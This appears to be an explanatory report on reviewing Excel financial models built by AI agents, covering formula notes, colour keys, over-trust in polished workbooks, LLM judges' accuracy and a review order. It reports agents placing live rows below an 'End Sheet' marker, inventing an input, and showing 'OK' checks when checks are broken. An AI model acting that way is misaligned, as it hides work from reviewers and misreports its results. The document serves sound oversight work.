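The house standards require a note on every formula that isn't obvious, giving the reason for the method rather than restating the formula in words. In Claude for Excel, both Claude models often left these notes out. For example, Fable's production-planning model uses matrix multiplication with no note saying why.

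A good note can expose an error of judgment that the formula alone would not. For the example company's tax formula, =E5*$B1, the note "operating profit × tax rate" adds nothing. But if the note reads "taxed before interest, because interest isn't deductible", a reviewer who knows the tax rules can object at once.

Claude for Excel sometimes contradicted the sheet's colour key by colouring a whole change log blue, which was reserved for inputs, or calculations on the current sheet green, which was reserved for links to other sheets. Poeltl and colleagues consider a key that the sheet doesn't follow more misleading than no key. That seems right for a reviewer who uses the colours to decide which cells to skip.

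Agents also put live inputs where a careful reader might not look. The starting files marked the bottom of the assumptions sheet with "End Sheet", but GPT-6 Astra often continued below that marker, in one case with 42 rows of controls and timing calculations. Excel did not treat these rows as hidden, so a search for hidden rows would have missed them.

Some workbooks made by agents are hard even to read. GPT-6 in ChatGPT Pro froze so many rows at the top of one sheet that the reader had to zoom out to 40% to scroll through the rest. In other workbooks, columns were too narrow and showed ### instead of numbers. These faults take minutes to fix and don't affect the results, but they make a tired reviewer more likely to stop reading.

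### Does polish make people less careful?

A neat workbook could mislead a reviewer because, when people build spreadsheets, the neat ones are often more accurate. In Kruck's experiment, the students with the best-laid-out spreadsheets made far fewer errors than those with the worst. A reviewer used to human work may trust an agent's neat workbook for the same reason, but an agent can easily produce clean formatting without understanding the task.

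An older experiment by Reithel, Nichols and Robinson supports the first half of this argument. They asked people how confident they were in four spreadsheets, each either small or large and either poorly or nicely formatted. People were most confident in the large, nicely formatted one.

For Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), researchers classified what users did in 9,830 conversations with Claude in one week of January. In about 12% of them, Claude produced a finished item such as a document or a program. Users in those conversations gave more detailed instructions but questioned the results less:

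| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced a finished item |
|---|---|
| Specifying a format | +14.5 percentage points |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

The drops are modest, and polish may not have caused them. People may have asked for finished items mainly when accuracy mattered less, or they may have tested the items outside the conversation. The second explanation is especially likely for a spreadsheet, which a user would normally open and check in Excel. The data also cover all kinds of items, not financial models in particular.

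The evidence makes over-trust plausible but does not establish it for agent-built models. A firm could easily test for it by occasionally putting a well-formatted workbook with a known error through its normal review.

### AI models as reviewers

Written conventions also help when the reviewer is another AI model. The LLM judge in MBABench-2.0 receives the agent's workbook, the correct solution and the starting file as text, along with a list of stored settings from which it infers how the sheets look. It then assesses the workbook against each criterion in turn.

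Experts checked the judge's 1,152 verdicts on 12 workbooks and agreed with 96.4% of them. High agreement was easier to reach because most criteria in most workbooks were met. The published error rates imply about 220 violations, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the experts about 81% of the time.

When this judge reported a violation, it was right about 92% of the time, so its complaints are worth acting on. Its approval is worth less, because it missed 11.1% of the violations. If a workbook has ten violations and the misses are independent, the chance that the judge overlooks at least one is:

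1 − 0.889¹⁰ ≈ 69%

Running the judge several times probably helps. On pairs of workbooks with and without a planted violation, single verdicts were right 98.2% of the time, and the majority of three verdicts was right 99.5% of the time (217 of 218 workbooks). But a majority vote can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. The judge also found planted violations more easily than real ones.

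A stronger AI model may also help. When Poeltl and colleagues had Fable 5.1 regrade 303 workbooks, it was stricter than the first judge in 60% of their disagreements and scored the workbooks about two points lower on average. They did not check its grades against the experts', so the extra problems it flagged could be violations the first judge missed, false alarms or both.

Detailed criteria also made the judge in FrontierFinance more useful. With the criteria, the correlation between its scores and the experts' scores rose from 0.20 to 0.62. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge's scores accounted for about 38% of the variation in the experts' scores, up from 4%.

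Part of this gain may come from how Krumdick and colleagues set up the comparison. Without the criteria, the judge gave the whole workbook one score out of 100, following a short guide written by someone with no financial expertise. With the criteria, it assessed one category at a time. Splitting the assessment into categories might have helped even without expert criteria.

Explicit conventions should still make grading easier. With a house standard, a judge that sees operating costs of −380 only has to compare the sign with the rule, instead of deciding for itself whether that is an acceptable way to show costs. Two reviewers are also more likely to agree on whether one cell sets the start date than on whether the model is easy to update.

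Human reviewers also need the help of a standard layout. The graders in FrontierFinance gave very similar scores. When they disagreed with the lead expert, it was usually about whether the workbook was verifiable, maintainable and reliable, and rarely about whether a number was right.

It can take several attempts to write a rule that a judge applies correctly. When the judge misread some criteria, Poeltl and colleagues had to add notes, such as an instruction to recognise a cover sheet by its contents and not by its name.

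The 96.4% also doesn't measure whether the final answers are right, which is what a client cares about most. In MBABench-2.0, a program checks those answers against known ones, and the LLM judge grades other criteria with the correct solution at hand. A firm reviewing a new financial model has neither the answers nor the solution. An AI reviewer could be very good at checking conventions and still miss a wrong valuation.

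Judging whether an assumption is sensible is harder still. Suppose the example company's revenue is expected to rise from 500 to 600, and an agent forecasts operating costs at 76% of revenue, the same share as this year, which gives 456. If 100 of this year's 380 of costs is rent that won't change, the forecast should be 436. The 76% can be blue, labelled, sourced from the accounts and used consistently in every year, but the reviewer can't spot the error without knowing about the rent.

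Krumdick and colleagues also found this weakness in their human experts. The experts' financial models were mechanically sound, but some used a flat percentage of sales, a fixed growth rate without a reason, or a short average despite a visible trend. A convention can require a reason beside each assumption, and an AI model can check that it is there, but a person who knows the business should read it.

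### What to review first

No experiment has tested the best order for reviewing an agent's workbook. Powell and colleagues said in 2008 that nobody had compared methods of auditing working spreadsheets, and they refined their own by trial and error on more than 100. Their method starts with maps of copied formulas, which suits a search for faulty formulas. But most wrong answers by the stronger agents come from misread instructions or poor judgment, so the evidence favours starting a review of an agent's work with the request.

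The reviewer should reread the request before opening the workbook and note the facts the model must match. A program can then list every typed number in the file, including any below an "End Sheet" marker. Comparing that list with the source documents would show that operating costs were entered as 330 instead of 380 and that the receivables of 60 were invented. There is no point in reading the formulas until the inputs are right.

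Next, the reviewer recalculates the workbook in a separate program, changes a few inputs, and works out the most important figures from the request without looking at the agent's formulas. The reviewer doesn't rely on the agent's own "OK", which can appear even when checks are broken. In the example company, the reviewer calculates tax of 14 but the workbook shows 16, so the reviewer knows to check the tax formulas.

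When each row uses one formula across all its columns, software can confirm that the row is consistent, and the reviewer reads only one formula per row. The consistency check catches errors that the earlier steps tend to miss, such as a number typed over a formula in month 37.

A reviewer who checks only the cells that an automatic tool flags can miss many errors. One of the tools that Powell and colleagues used left 64% of the faulty cells unflagged, and their auditors found many of those errors by looking at the pattern of the whole sheet. An AI model can usefully do a first reading, as long as the reviewer also reads rows it did not flag.

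If the formulas are too nested to read, the reviewer should send the workbook back and have the agent split them into separate rows. An hour of the agent's time costs far less than a day of the reviewer's, though the reviewer then has to check the rebuilt workbook from the beginning.
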